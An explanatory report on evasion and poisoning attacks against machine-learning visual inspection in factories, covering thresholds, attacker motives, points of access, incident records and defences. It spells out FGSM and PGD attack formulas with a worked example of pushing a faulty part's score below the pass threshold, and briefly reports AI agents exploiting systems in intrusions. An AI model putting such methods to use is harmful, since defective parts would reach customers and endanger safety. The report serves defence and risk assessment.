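# Evasion and Poisoning Attacks on Automated Visual Quality Inspection, and Their Financial and Supply-Chain Costs

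## How a camera system decides whether a part passes

Automated visual quality inspection uses cameras and software to judge whether a manufactured part is good enough to ship. A station on the production line photographs each part, a program examines the images, and a machine lets the part continue or pushes it into a reject bin. Older stations apply hand-written rules, such as a limit on the number of dark pixels inside a circle. Newer ones use machine-learning models, which learn from example images to tell good parts from faulty ones.

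A camera inspection station makes two kinds of mistake. An escape is a faulty part that passes inspection and leaves the plant. A false reject is a good part that fails inspection. Dust, an ageing lamp or an unfamiliar kind of defect can cause either one. Someone who wants faulty goods to ship can also cause escapes deliberately, by tampering with the images or with the examples used to train the model.

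Estimates of how many factories use AI inspection differ widely, mostly because they count different populations. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, a chapter on the European Union, reports that 2.7% of manufacturers with ten or more employees used AI image recognition in 2024, and 10.6% used AI of any kind. The share using any AI was about a quarter in pharmaceuticals and electronics and 7% in food processing. These figures are probably low by now, since AI use across all EU businesses rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the European Data Portal. Cognex's *Manufacturers Increasingly Expect AI Vision Systems to Deliver Both High Performance and Simplicity* (2026) reports much higher use. Of the 500-odd manufacturers, equipment makers and integrators surveyed, 57% already used AI in their vision systems and another 30% planned to. Cognex sells machine-vision equipment, and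 its respondents ranged from mid-sized to global companies, so the 57% describes firms that were already likely customers.

### One part's path through the station

Lighting matters as much as the camera. A fine scratch on polished metal can vanish under direct light but stand out under light from a low angle, because the smooth surface reflects that light away from the lens and only the edges of the scratch scatter it back. A lamp behind the part gives a sharp outline but hides the surface. Models depend on these conditions staying the same. Yuegang Zhao of the inspection company KPM Analytics, interviewed in DairyReporter's *Is AI vision worth the hype?* (2026), says changes in lighting, condensation and new raw-material suppliers can degrade a model and force retraining.

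*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a station that Bosch's Indian company developed for fuel-injector needles and runs in series production. A defect on a curved, shiny surface may show only from certain angles, so a motor turns each needle through a full circle, stopping every 20 degrees. At each of the 18 stops, one camera photographs the seat (the end with the sealing line) and another photographs the shaft, producing 36 images per needle. Turning and photographing take about 55% of the station's cycle, and handling the part and running the models take the rest.

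Software then prepares the images, often by dividing them into patches. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on a pharmaceutical line that inspects strips of five plastic vials filled with liquid. The system takes three pictures of each strip and divides each picture into 20 patches, four per vial, so the model has to judge 60 patches in the half second before the next set of pictures. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) reports a similar pace, about 50 milliseconds per region, on the kind of hardware that inspection stations already have. These time limits restrict how much extra checking a plant can add at the station itself.

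In the last step, the computer reduces its findings to OK or not OK and sends the verdict to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged industrial computer that runs the machinery. In the electronics line described in *Automated Defect Detection for Mass-Produced Electronic Components Based on YOLO Object Detection* (2025), an ordinary PC handles the cameras and the model, while PLCs drive the clamps, push rods and valves that move the components. The PLCs also keep a second count as confirmation. If the verdict on a faulty part is wrong, the part ships, whatever caused the error.

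### The models

Three kinds of model do the judging, and they differ in what they need for training and in what they put out.

A classifier learns from images that people have labelled good or bad, then classifies each new image as a whole. Bosch uses one for the needle's shaft, where faults affect the look of the entire image and their exact location doesn't matter. Classifiers need many examples of faulty parts, but a well-run factory makes few, and the rarest faults may be the most important to catch.

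An object detector draws a box round each defect and names its type. The best-known detectors are the YOLO models, which the electronics line uses. A segmentation model is similar but traces the defect's outline, and Bosch uses one for the seat. Because these models give a mark's location and size, a plant can apply its own written standards to it. The Bosch station uses fixed rules that discard any detection no larger than 8 by 8 pixels. The rules tolerate marks up to 28 by 28 pixels over most of the lower seat, but only one mark, smaller than 18 by 18 pixels, beside the sealing line. More than five tolerated marks in a single frame count as a defect. The engineers used a calibration target to convert these limits from existing quality standards in millimetres.

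The rules greatly reduced false rejects, even though the models' outputs were identical with and without them. Krishnaraj and Chopade tested the station on 380 needles, of which 104 were faulty. When any detection in any view was enough for rejection, the station caught all 104 but also rejected 159 good needles, or 57.6% of them. With the rules in place, it still caught all 104 and rejected 30 good needles, or 10.9%. With 36 images per needle, false alarms on about 2.4% of images would be enough to produce the 57.6% rate, if the errors were independent. The perfect catch rate calls for some caution, because a station that really missed 2% of faulty needles would still catch all 104 about one time in eight.

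An anomaly detector avoids the shortage of bad examples by learning only or mainly from images of good parts, and flags whatever differs from them. Some detectors compare a new image with stored features of good ones. Ferrari and colleagues' vial inspection takes another route. A network learns to compress pictures of good vials and redraw them. It has had no practice at redrawing a crack or a foreign particle, so it redraws them badly, and the mismatch becomes the anomaly score:

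φ = 1 − SSIM(X, X̂)

Here X is the original patch, X̂ is the redrawn one, and SSIM is a standard measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. A perfect redrawing therefore scores 0, and a higher score means a defect is more likely. If any of the 60 patches scores too high, the machine rejects the whole strip.

Such a detector can catch a defect nobody has collected an example of. It may also flag harmless variation it hasn't seen before, so the good examples have to cover everything harmless that the line produces. For instance, to account for the bubbles that handling stirs up in the vials, Ferrari and colleagues photographed 782 good strips ten times each and added processed images in which moving bubbles stood out or faded. They then cut the images into 2,815,200 training patches.

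It is hard to say how many images a system needs, because the count depends on the unit. The figures of 782 plastic strips and 2.8 million describe the same data, though the first sounds small and the second large. Cognex lists "reduced data requirements" among the features of newer products but gives no figure. Zhao, who also sells these systems, says that gathering the samples "can take months" and that an expert has to keep monitoring the model's performance afterwards. Even with smaller requirements, someone has to assemble the training set, and any errors in it can affect the model's decisions.

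### Scores, thresholds and the trade between two errors

The machine rejects a part that scores above a set threshold and releases one that scores below it. Choosing the threshold requires some faulty parts, even if the model was trained without any. Ferrari and colleagues set theirs using a batch of good and defective samples that they kept separate from the parts in the final test.

If some good parts score higher than some faulty ones, no threshold can pass every good part and reject every faulty one. Raising the threshold passes more good parts but also more faulty ones. Lowering it rejects more of both, and Zhao warns food producers that an over-sensitive system "will reject good product alongside bad".

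A hypothetical production line makes 1,000,000 parts a year, of which 1%, or 10,000, are faulty. Inspection catches 98% of the faulty parts and wrongly rejects 0.5% of the good ones.

- Of the 10,000 faulty parts, the station rejects 9,800 and passes 200. Those are the escapes.
- Of the 990,000 good parts, it rejects 4,950 and passes 985,050.
- The plant ships 985,250 parts, among them 200 faulty ones, which comes to about 203 faulty parts per million shipped.

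About a third of the rejected parts are good. This baseline is generous compared with the Bosch test, where the false-reject rate was more than twenty times higher. However, Bosch's test batch had an unusually high share of faulty needles, which Bosch chose to cover its typical defects.

The table shows how these numbers change when the threshold moves by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of a bell curve's width) in each direction. It assumes that the scores of good parts and faulty parts follow two bell curves of equal width that overlap just enough to produce the baseline. Real scores rarely follow such regular curves, but the same pattern holds.

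| Threshold | Escapes a year | False rejects a year | Faulty parts per million shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | about 53 | about 18,800 | about 55 |
| Baseline | 200 | 4,950 | 203 |
| Higher | about 600 | about 1,040 | about 607 |

Lowering the threshold prevents 147 escapes but rejects nearly 14,000 more good parts, or about 94 for each escape avoided. Raising it passes only about ten more good parts for each extra escape. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on the cost of an escape relative to that of a scrapped part, which is very different for a biscuit than for a fuel injector.

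Researchers usually want to compare models without choosing a threshold, so they use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random faulty part scores higher than a random good one. A perfect model reaches 100%, guessing gives 50%, and 0% means every good part scores above every faulty one.

The standard public test set for anomaly detectors is MVTec AD, which has 15 categories and marks the defects pixel by pixel. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) uses it alongside three private datasets from pharmaceutical inspection, on which the paper's method raised the average AUROC from 98.1% to 98.6%.

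A model with an AUROC of 98.6% may still miss too many faulty parts for a factory. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the example line has an AUROC of about 99.95%. A model at 98.6%, with its threshold set to reject the same 0.5% of good parts, would miss about 30% of the faulty ones, or nearly 3,000 escapes a year instead of 200. AUROC is therefore useful for ranking models but a poor guide to how many faulty parts leave the plant. Estimating that requires the catch rate at the threshold in use.

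### Errors that someone causes on purpose

Everything so far assumes that the errors are accidental. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023), a paper on visual inspection, divides deliberate attacks by when they happen. An evasion attack happens after training, while the model is in use. The attacker changes the input, often in a way that looks normal to a person, so that the model decides wrongly. On an inspection line, this means getting a faulty part's score below the threshold. A poisoning attack happens earlier. The attacker corrupts the training images, their labels or the training process, and the finished model then makes errors on parts that nobody has tampered with. On the example line, each percentage point that either attack takes off the catch rate lets through another 100 faulty parts a year.

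An attack's difficulty depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal numerical settings, and can calculate which change to an image will lower the score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and must either try changes and see how the model's verdict responds, or work out a change on a similar model and hope that it also fools the one in the factory.

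## Who might attack an inspection system, and through which points of access

Research papers often name factory inspection as a possible target for attackers. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on image models, calls industrial quality control a "critical vulnerability" because an attack could make defective products pass. This is a single sentence about a hypothetical attack, in a list that also covers road signs, medical scans and fraud detection. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* calls data poisoning the most concerning machine-learning security risk to industry. However, companies can be concerned about attacks without having experienced one. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants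 didn't know how to respond to questions about attacks on models, and worried mainly about poisoning.

There are good reasons for the concern. A single automated verdict releases the part, often without anyone looking at it. Image models are also easy to mislead. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a well-known classifier recognised a photograph of a robin with 98% confidence, but put the bird in the wrong category after each pixel was changed by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice. Many inspection systems build on a public pretrained model, a network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. An attacker can download the same network and practise attacks on it. Finally, a wrong pass leaves no immediate trace, because the defective part goes on to a customer instead of into a reject bin where an engineer could find it.

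However, inspection is also convenient to study. With public image sets such as MVTec AD, a researcher can test an attack on defect detection without visiting a factory. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks, while only 20% experimented on real machine-learning systems. The review is not specific to inspection, but it suggests that researchers choose targets for which data are readily available. Many papers about attacks on inspection are therefore poor evidence that anyone is attempting such attacks.

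### Who would gain from a faulty part that passes

A supplier with substandard goods has the most direct motive, since it doesn't have to scrap any faulty part that its customer accepts. If the customer inspects deliveries by camera, the supplier controls the part but probably not the camera or the model. It could try to hide a defect, for example under a coating. It would usually be easier to falsify the test certificate, or to mix a few bad parts into a large delivery and hope that the customer checks only some of it. If the customer relies on the supplier's own inspection, the supplier can simply falsify the results.

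An insider under pressure to meet an output target may tamper with inspection to earn a bonus or avoid a reprimand. Operators, shift managers and engineers also have the best access. Some can put rejected parts back on the line, and others can change the threshold or choose the images for retraining. On the example line, moving to the higher threshold would triple the escapes but cut total rejections by 29%, from 14,750 to about 10,440, so the plant's figures would appear to improve. Engineers also raise thresholds for legitimate reasons, which makes bad intent hard to prove.

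A competitor might gain if the manufacturer had to recall its products or lost a contract, but the benefit would be delayed, uncertain and shared with other competitors. A competitor also normally has no access to the inspection system unless it bribes an employee or breaks into the network. Hiring away key staff or offering a lower price is simpler and isn't a crime.

An extortionist wants money quickly, and defects that nobody notices put no pressure on the victim, so locking the plant's computers to stop production is a more obvious threat. But a criminal who had broken into the network could also extort the plant by claiming to have altered the inspection model weeks ago. Even if the claim were false, the plant might have to treat everything shipped since then as a suspect population, meaning parts that it must recheck or recall because it can't trust their inspection. A plant that keeps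 a verified copy of its model and regularly checks shipped parts by another method could test the claim quickly.

A state could want faulty components in an opponent's weapons, vehicles or power grid. It can wait years for the effect, and of the five attackers it would have the most use for a hidden defect. It could also best afford the specialists to arrange one, and it has the money to reach a plant through software suppliers or equipment vendors. It would still have simpler options, such as stealing designs, disrupting production or recruiting an employee who already has access.

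### Kobe Steel's falsified inspection data

A manufacturer's own staff can have a motive to pass substandard goods. In 2017 the Japanese metals company Kobe Steel disclosed that its staff had been falsifying quality data. The following March, Kobe Steel (2018) summarised an outside investigation, which found that some staff had altered inspection data so that products appeared to meet customers' specifications, and others had invented test results for products that nobody had measured. In October 2017 the company counted 525 customers that had received such products, and the investigation then found new cases affecting 163 customers. The metals included aluminium for cars, aircraft and trains, and copper for semiconductors.

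Workers and managers at nine Kobe Steel production sites took part in the fabrication, according to BBC's *Kobe blames poor controls and profit focus for data breach*. An executive quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Kobe Steel blames data scandal on focus on profit, lack of controls* (2017) said that some of the fabrication had gone on for ten years. Two executive officers who had earlier worked at the plants knew about it and didn't report it to their superior. A third, who learned of it in April 2017, decided only to phase out the nonconforming shipments.

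Kobe Steel's explanation closely fits the case of an insider under pressure to maintain output. Its divisions accepted orders without checking whether their plants could meet the specifications, and the company had a culture of putting winning orders and meeting deadlines ahead of quality. Some employees assumed that a product below specification could ship as long as it was safe. Kobe Steel's *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee's Investigation* (2018) adds that falsifying results was "readily feasible", partly because one person could enter test data alone.

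None of this required machine learning, since staff who can type in a passing result have no reason to fool a camera. The company's remedy was to automate the recording of test data and eliminate one-person data entry as far as possible. This removes the easiest way to falsify results, but not the motive. In a plant where a camera and a model produce the record, someone under the same pressure would have to change the threshold, the labels or the images. Automation makes falsification harder for most employees but gives more power to the few who control the software.

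### The points of access

An attacker can interfere with an inspection verdict at several points, many of which do not involve the model. The table lists these in the order in which a part and its image pass through the station, followed by the points involved in building the system. An audit sample, which is a set of parts that the plant takes after inspection and rechecks by an independent method, helps protect almost all of them.

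| Point of access | What interference could do | Who can usually reach it | Basic safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | Hide the defect from the camera | Suppliers, line staff | Audit sample |
| Light | Hide a scratch in glare or shadow | Line and maintenance staff | Regular test with a part known to be faulty |
| Camera | Blur the defect or move it out of view | Line and maintenance staff | The same test, plus locked settings |
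| Image link | Replace or alter the picture on its way to the model | IT staff, network intruders | Separate network, authenticated images |
| Model file | Substitute a model that passes certain faults | Engineers, vendors, intruders | Digital signature on the approved file |
| Threshold setting | Pass parts with higher anomaly scores | Engineers, shift managers, intruders | Second person's approval, permanent change log |
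| Training images | Teach the model that a defect is normal | Engineers, data suppliers | Record of where every image came from |
| Labels | Teach the model to call faulty parts good | Labelling staff and contractors | Independent relabelling of a sample |
| Outside vendors | Introduce any of these changes through an update or remote support | Vendors, and anyone who breaks into their systems | Test in isolation before installation |

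Evasion attacks use the first four points. Poisoning attacks use the training images and labels, or can arrive in a model that an outsider has trained. Changing the threshold and intercepting the verdict on its way to the PLC belong to neither category, because the model still scores every part correctly.

Outside vendors deserve particular attention because few manufacturers build an entire station themselves. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 studies in *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* and say that purchased components and outside connections keep adding entry points to industrial systems. Smith and Ingram (2025) give examples from the software that AI developers share in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on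 Hugging Face, a site for downloading pretrained models, and others were still appearing a year later. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The installation software fetched the malicious version, which collected user names and files.

Those incidents show that shared components are a practical way into an organisation, but they are not evidence that anyone has tampered with a model's predictions. The malicious models ran hidden code on the computers that loaded them, as any other malware would. Smith and Ingram recommend checking a downloaded model against a cryptographic checksum or signature, which reveals whether the file has changed since its publisher released it. This check can't detect a model that the publisher poisoned before release, so they also advise scanning models for backdoors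 and testing them in isolation.

### Whether real attackers would bother with the model

The most studied evasion attacks rely on gradients. Attackers use the gradient to work out how the model's output would shift if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and so which combination of small changes would do the most damage. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely use gradients, because a deployed model is only one component of a larger system, and outsiders often can't see the model or even its immediate output. Attackers also tend to choose the easiest method that works.

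To test this, the researchers examined a commercial detector that uses image models to recognise phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to mislead the image models. Attackers had used crude tricks, such as blurring, cropping or stretching a logo, or changing or omitting the company's name. The researchers saw little resemblance to gradient attacks, although they acknowledged that they couldn't be certain how the pages were made.

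The sample is also limited to pages about which the detector was unsure, so it would have missed the most successful attacks, those that made the detector confident that a fake page was harmless. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, which shows that their conclusion is still current but adds no new evidence for it.

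An outsider would have difficulty fooling a factory camera by trial and error, because a black-box attacker needs many attempts and an inspection station doesn't normally accept pictures from the internet. A supplier would have to send real parts and wait, perhaps for weeks, to find out which ones the customer rejected. Even on cloud services that accept pictures from anyone, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that such attacks work less well than published studies suggest. Those studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 attempts.

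Someone who already has access to the software can use much simpler attacks that don't require computing gradients. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, points out that an intruder could just swap the names attached to a model's categories, so that a system that recognises a gun reports a turtle. On an inspection line, an intruder could swap "OK" and "not OK". A complete swap would fill the reject bin with good parts within minutes, so a careful intruder would exempt only one type of defect or raise the rejection threshold slightly.

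Insiders and vendors may hold the model file, which makes a white-box attack possible. Attackers also may not need to hide their changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that researchers usually limit themselves to changes that people can't see, but real attackers don't have to. If nobody looks at the images on a fast production line, even an obvious alteration might go unnoticed. This makes evasion easier than many experiments assume, but it also favours crude methods over mathematical ones.

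### Cheaper intrusion

Apruzzese and colleagues' argument depends on cost, and AI is changing the cost of breaking in. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), an article on the news site CyberScoop, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use software that directs an AI model to search a target for weaknesses and try to exploit them. They run it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and the AI agent found and exploited a database weakness within 90 minutes. The article also links to an FBI warning about one of these tools, and the warning lists manufacturing among the targets.

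Being small or obscure may therefore no longer protect a plant from attack. The tools could also supply expertise. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, participants had to alter phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Two professionals won with the fewest attempts, but took 42 days to submit their final entry, spending part of that time watching their rivals' results. Another contestant, working alone, finished in 12 days but needed almost twice as many attempts. Both attacks relied on a detailed understanding of web pages. If an AI system can provide comparable knowledge of inspection models, calculating an evasion attack also becomes easier.

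Even so, easier intrusion mainly strengthens the case for protecting thresholds, model files and training data. An attacker who gets in can still either change one setting or construct images that fool the model, and AI doesn't make changing the setting any harder. It also doesn't create a reason to ship faulty parts. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will increase the speed and scale of attacks but is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally. Johnson reports that the recent attacks exploited known weaknesses and that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them.

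### The record of real incidents

Two published searches of incident databases found no confirmed evasion or poisoning attack on a production line's inspection system. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The word "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The team found no evidence that any incident was caused by the subtly altered inputs that researchers study.

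Tuovinen and Halunen's *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* reports a broader search of six databases, including the AI Incident Database, in November 2023. It counted only deliberate attacks that exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm. Six incidents met all the criteria, and none took place in a factory. The six included people teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post hateful messages, users evading moderation on Facebook and TikTok, and the PyTorch package incident. Another 27 met the criteria only partly, and most of these were demonstrations without malicious intent.

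The incident most like an attack on inspection was a fraud against a Chinese local government's tax system, which used face recognition to control access. The criminals hijacked the camera, sent the system images they had chosen, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, cites a case with the same loss from ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Like an inspection station, the tax system relied on a camera image to make a valuable decision. The criminals' point of access corresponds to the camera or image link in the table, and they profited immediately.

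The six databases that Tuovinen and Halunen searched did not include ATLAS. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) draws mainly on ATLAS case studies and questions how many represent a practical threat. Academics had carried out some of the attacks without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to. In other cases, a real attacker would not have achieved anything useful. The AI Incident Database also includes demonstrations, so an entry in such a database is not always a crime. In *Incident 159*, security researchers at the Chinese company Tencent misled the lane recognition in a Tesla.

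A missing entry also does not prove that nothing happened. Both searches took place before the increase in AI-assisted intrusion in late 2026, and neither looked specifically for factories. Visible failures are also much more likely to become public. OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025) describes a malfunctioning robot that thrashed about and endangered workers in front of a surveillance camera. A faulty part that passes inspection produces no such footage, and when a customer finds it, the error could have many innocent causes. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *What Happens When the Inspection AI Fails* (2026) attributes missed defects to poor training examples, lighting, camera angles and small changes in the product. Unless the plant has kept the original image, the threshold in force that day and a trusted copy of the model, it may be unable to distinguish tampering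 from these causes.

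## Evasion: small image changes that turn a reject into a pass

An evasion attack can be purely digital. The attacker alters the image after the camera captures it, for example in the camera's software or on the image link, and does not change the part or its defect.

### Why tiny changes add up

A model receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour, from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. Researchers limit an attack with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any of these numbers. A common budget is 8/255, which lets an attacker move each number by up to eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

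The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here s is the anomaly score, the x's are the d pixel values, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. If the attacker changes each input xᵢ by a small amount ηᵢ, the score changes by the sum of all the products wᵢηᵢ. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel value that has a positive weight and brightens every one that has a negative weight, each time by the full ε. Every product then equals −ε|wᵢ|, and the total is

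change in s = −ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = −ε × m × d

where m is the average absolute weight. No other change within the budget can lower the score further, because no single product can be smaller than −ε|wᵢ|. *Ten years after ImageNet* uses the same calculation to explain why models with many inputs are so vulnerable. The change to each pixel stays small, but the number of pixels is huge.

For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose that the average absolute weight is 0.0001. With ε = 8/255, each input can lower the score by only about 0.000003, but together they lower it by

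150,528 × 0.0001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.47

A faulty part that scored 0.80 now scores 0.33, which is below the 0.50 threshold, so the machine passes it. A perturbation budget of just over 5/255 would have been enough.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score. If each pixel value moved up or down by eight levels at random, most of the effects would cancel out. With weights of equal size, the score would typically shift by about 0.0012, or 1/388 of the shift under the attack (388 is the square root of 150,528). A model can therefore handle grainy images well and still fail against a calculated change. This matters when reading claims of "robustness" in the inspection literature. For instance, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) use the word in *RobustDefect-LLM* for tests on artificially degraded images of metal surfaces, and state that they don't mean a guarantee. Such tests are useful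 for dust and bad focus, but they provide little information about attacks.

Real networks are not linear like the example, but many respond in a nearly linear way to changes of a few brightness levels, so small changes to many pixels can still add up to a wrong verdict. Doubling a camera's resolution doesn't necessarily make the model twice as vulnerable, because a model with more inputs would normally have smaller weights. An attacker also can't darken a pixel that is already black.

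### One step or several

In a real network there is no fixed list of weights to read off. The attacker uses the gradient at the current image instead, which gives a slope for each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

In this formula, x is the original image, y is its correct label and θ is the model's internal settings. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel value, so each value moves by the full ε. For a faulty part, the correct label is "faulty", so raising the loss pushes the model towards "good". On a linear model, FGSM produces exactly the best possible change derived above.

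*Ten years after ImageNet* states that the step guarantees a higher loss. That holds for a linear model, but in a curved one the slope at the starting point may be misleading by the end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

x_{t+1} = Π_ε(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x_t, y)))

The step size is α, and Π_ε limits each pixel value to within ε of the original. Ten steps of 2/255 could change a pixel value by 20/255, but a budget of 8/255 limits the change to 8/255. PGD takes ten gradient calculations here instead of FGSM's one, and usually finds a more damaging image within the same budget. *Self-healing neural networks via modular patch layers* credits FGSM to Goodfellow and colleagues and PGD to Madry and colleagues, and describes PGD as a benchmark for testing defences.

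Both formulas as written push the model toward any wrong answer. If a model only chooses between "good" and "faulty", any error on a faulty part is an escape. If it also names the type of defect, the attack may only change the label from "scratch" to "dent", and the part is still rejected. An attacker who wants the part to ship would then use what Zarras (2025), in *Testing the limits*, calls a targeted attack, which lowers the loss for one chosen category, here "good".

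### Attacks calculated on a different model

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, but an outsider can run them on a substitute model, called a surrogate, trained on similar images. The altered images often fool the real model to some degree too, because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar patterns. Zarras also describes grey-box attacks, a middle case where the attacker knows some details, such as which public pretrained network the model builds on and how the software prepares its images. A former contractor, or a competitor that uses the same equipment vendor, could plausibly know this much.

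An attack can lose much of its effect when images altered to fool one model, the surrogate, are used against another. In *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, a pre-2025 study of chest X-rays, FGSM and PGD each reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 91% to 8%. The same altered images reduced the target model's accuracy from 87% to 64% with FGSM and 67% with PGD. The transferred attacks still caused substantial damage, but PGD did no better than the simpler FGSM, perhaps because it fits its changes more closely to the surrogate.

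Both models in that study were trained on the same public X-ray dataset. To match those conditions, someone attacking a factory would need hundreds of images of the right part under the right lighting, and the attack would probably work less well without them. An insider could copy such images from the training folder, but someone with that access can often copy the model too.

### The tests on Philips soother parts

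The best-known experiment on real factory images comes from STAR, an EU research project on AI in manufacturing. Among other parts, it studied the "cherry", the upper part of a baby's soother, which Philips makes in Drachten, the Netherlands. Babies put these parts in their mouths, so a missed defect can cause harm. Rožanec and colleagues assume the attacker exploits a weakness in the inspection camera to alter its images before the model classifies them.

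The STAR team attacked a convolutional network, a standard type of image model, with four methods from a free software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and NewtonFool. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves an image from one category to another, and NewtonFool gradually lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer. The team trained a new baseline model for each attack, and these models classified between 93% and 98% of normal images correctly. Accuracy fell below 30% under DeepFool, FGSM and PGD, but only to 84% under NewtonFool.

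The team then tried filters that clean up an image before the model sees it:

- Feature squeezing reduces the number of brightness levels.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail, as it does when a phone saves a photograph.
- Spatial smoothing blends each pixel with its neighbours.
- Total variation minimisation redraws the image with as little unnecessary variation as possible.

The first three defences each brought accuracy back to 98% against DeepFool, but total variation minimisation failed. All the defences failed against FGSM and PGD. This is probably because DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses the decision boundary, so a slight disturbance can push it back, while FGSM and PGD use the full change they are allowed and move the image further past the boundary.

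Rožanec and colleagues conclude that there is no clear match between attacks and defences, which makes planning difficult, but they write that adversarial training, their fifth defence, "seems robust". Adversarial training adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training set, so the model learns to classify them properly. If this robustness extends to FGSM and PGD, the statement that all defences failed against those two attacks probably refers only to the four filters.

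### Accuracy does not count escapes

Accuracy counts both rejected good parts and accepted faulty parts as errors, so an accuracy below 30% doesn't necessarily mean that more than 70% of faulty parts would pass. Suppose that a test set contains 500 good and 500 faulty parts and that accuracy falls to 30%, which means 700 errors. If the model rejects all 500 good parts, only 200 faulty parts (40%) pass, but the accuracy would be the same if all 500 faulty parts passed and 200 good parts were rejected. Experiments usually attack every image in the test set, although someone who wants to ship defective goods has no reason to alter the images of good parts.

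*Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures* reports an example from another field, in which a classifier separated real photographs from AI-generated pictures. Its accuracy fell from more than 99% to 45% under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.01. It still recognised 83% of the real photographs, but the published precision and recall imply that it recognised only about 7% of the generated ones. If the generated pictures had been faulty parts, about 93% of them would have passed inspection.

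The opposite problem arises on a real line, where faulty parts are rare. On the example line, inspection normally judges 99.5% of a million parts correctly. If an attacker made all 10,000 faulty parts pass and did not affect the good ones, accuracy would still be 98.5%. A plant that monitored only accuracy could easily overlook that inspection was no longer catching any defects.

### How far adversarial training was tested

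For details of the soother experiment, Rožanec and colleagues refer to an earlier STAR publication, *Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022), but that paper studies two other Philips products. One dataset has 592 images of decorative shaver caps, some with flow lines or marks from moulding. The other has 3,564 images of printed logos, including 244 printed double and 620 with gaps. The paper describes the project's method in much more detail but can't be used to confirm the soother results.

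Anastasiou and colleagues trained a base model, then used ten attack methods against it to create altered images. They added these images, with their original labels, to the training data and trained a second model. This model generally recovered more accuracy on the attacked images than the filters did, and the researchers call this method, adversarial training, the most effective single defence. The results were less consistent when the model had to name the defect type. For the logos, adversarial training slightly reduced accuracy under some attacks that had barely affected the base model.

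The weakness of this test is that the altered images were made to fool the base model, and Anastasiou and colleagues report no new attack calculated on the retrained one. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the gradients, so for the retrained model the old images are closer to a transferred attack, and that model has also been trained on images produced in the same way. An intruder who obtained the new model could run FGSM or PGD again. The experiment shows that a model can learn to handle a known collection of altered images, which gives some protection against an outsider with an old copy of the model, but it doesn't show that the model is robust to someone who has the current one.

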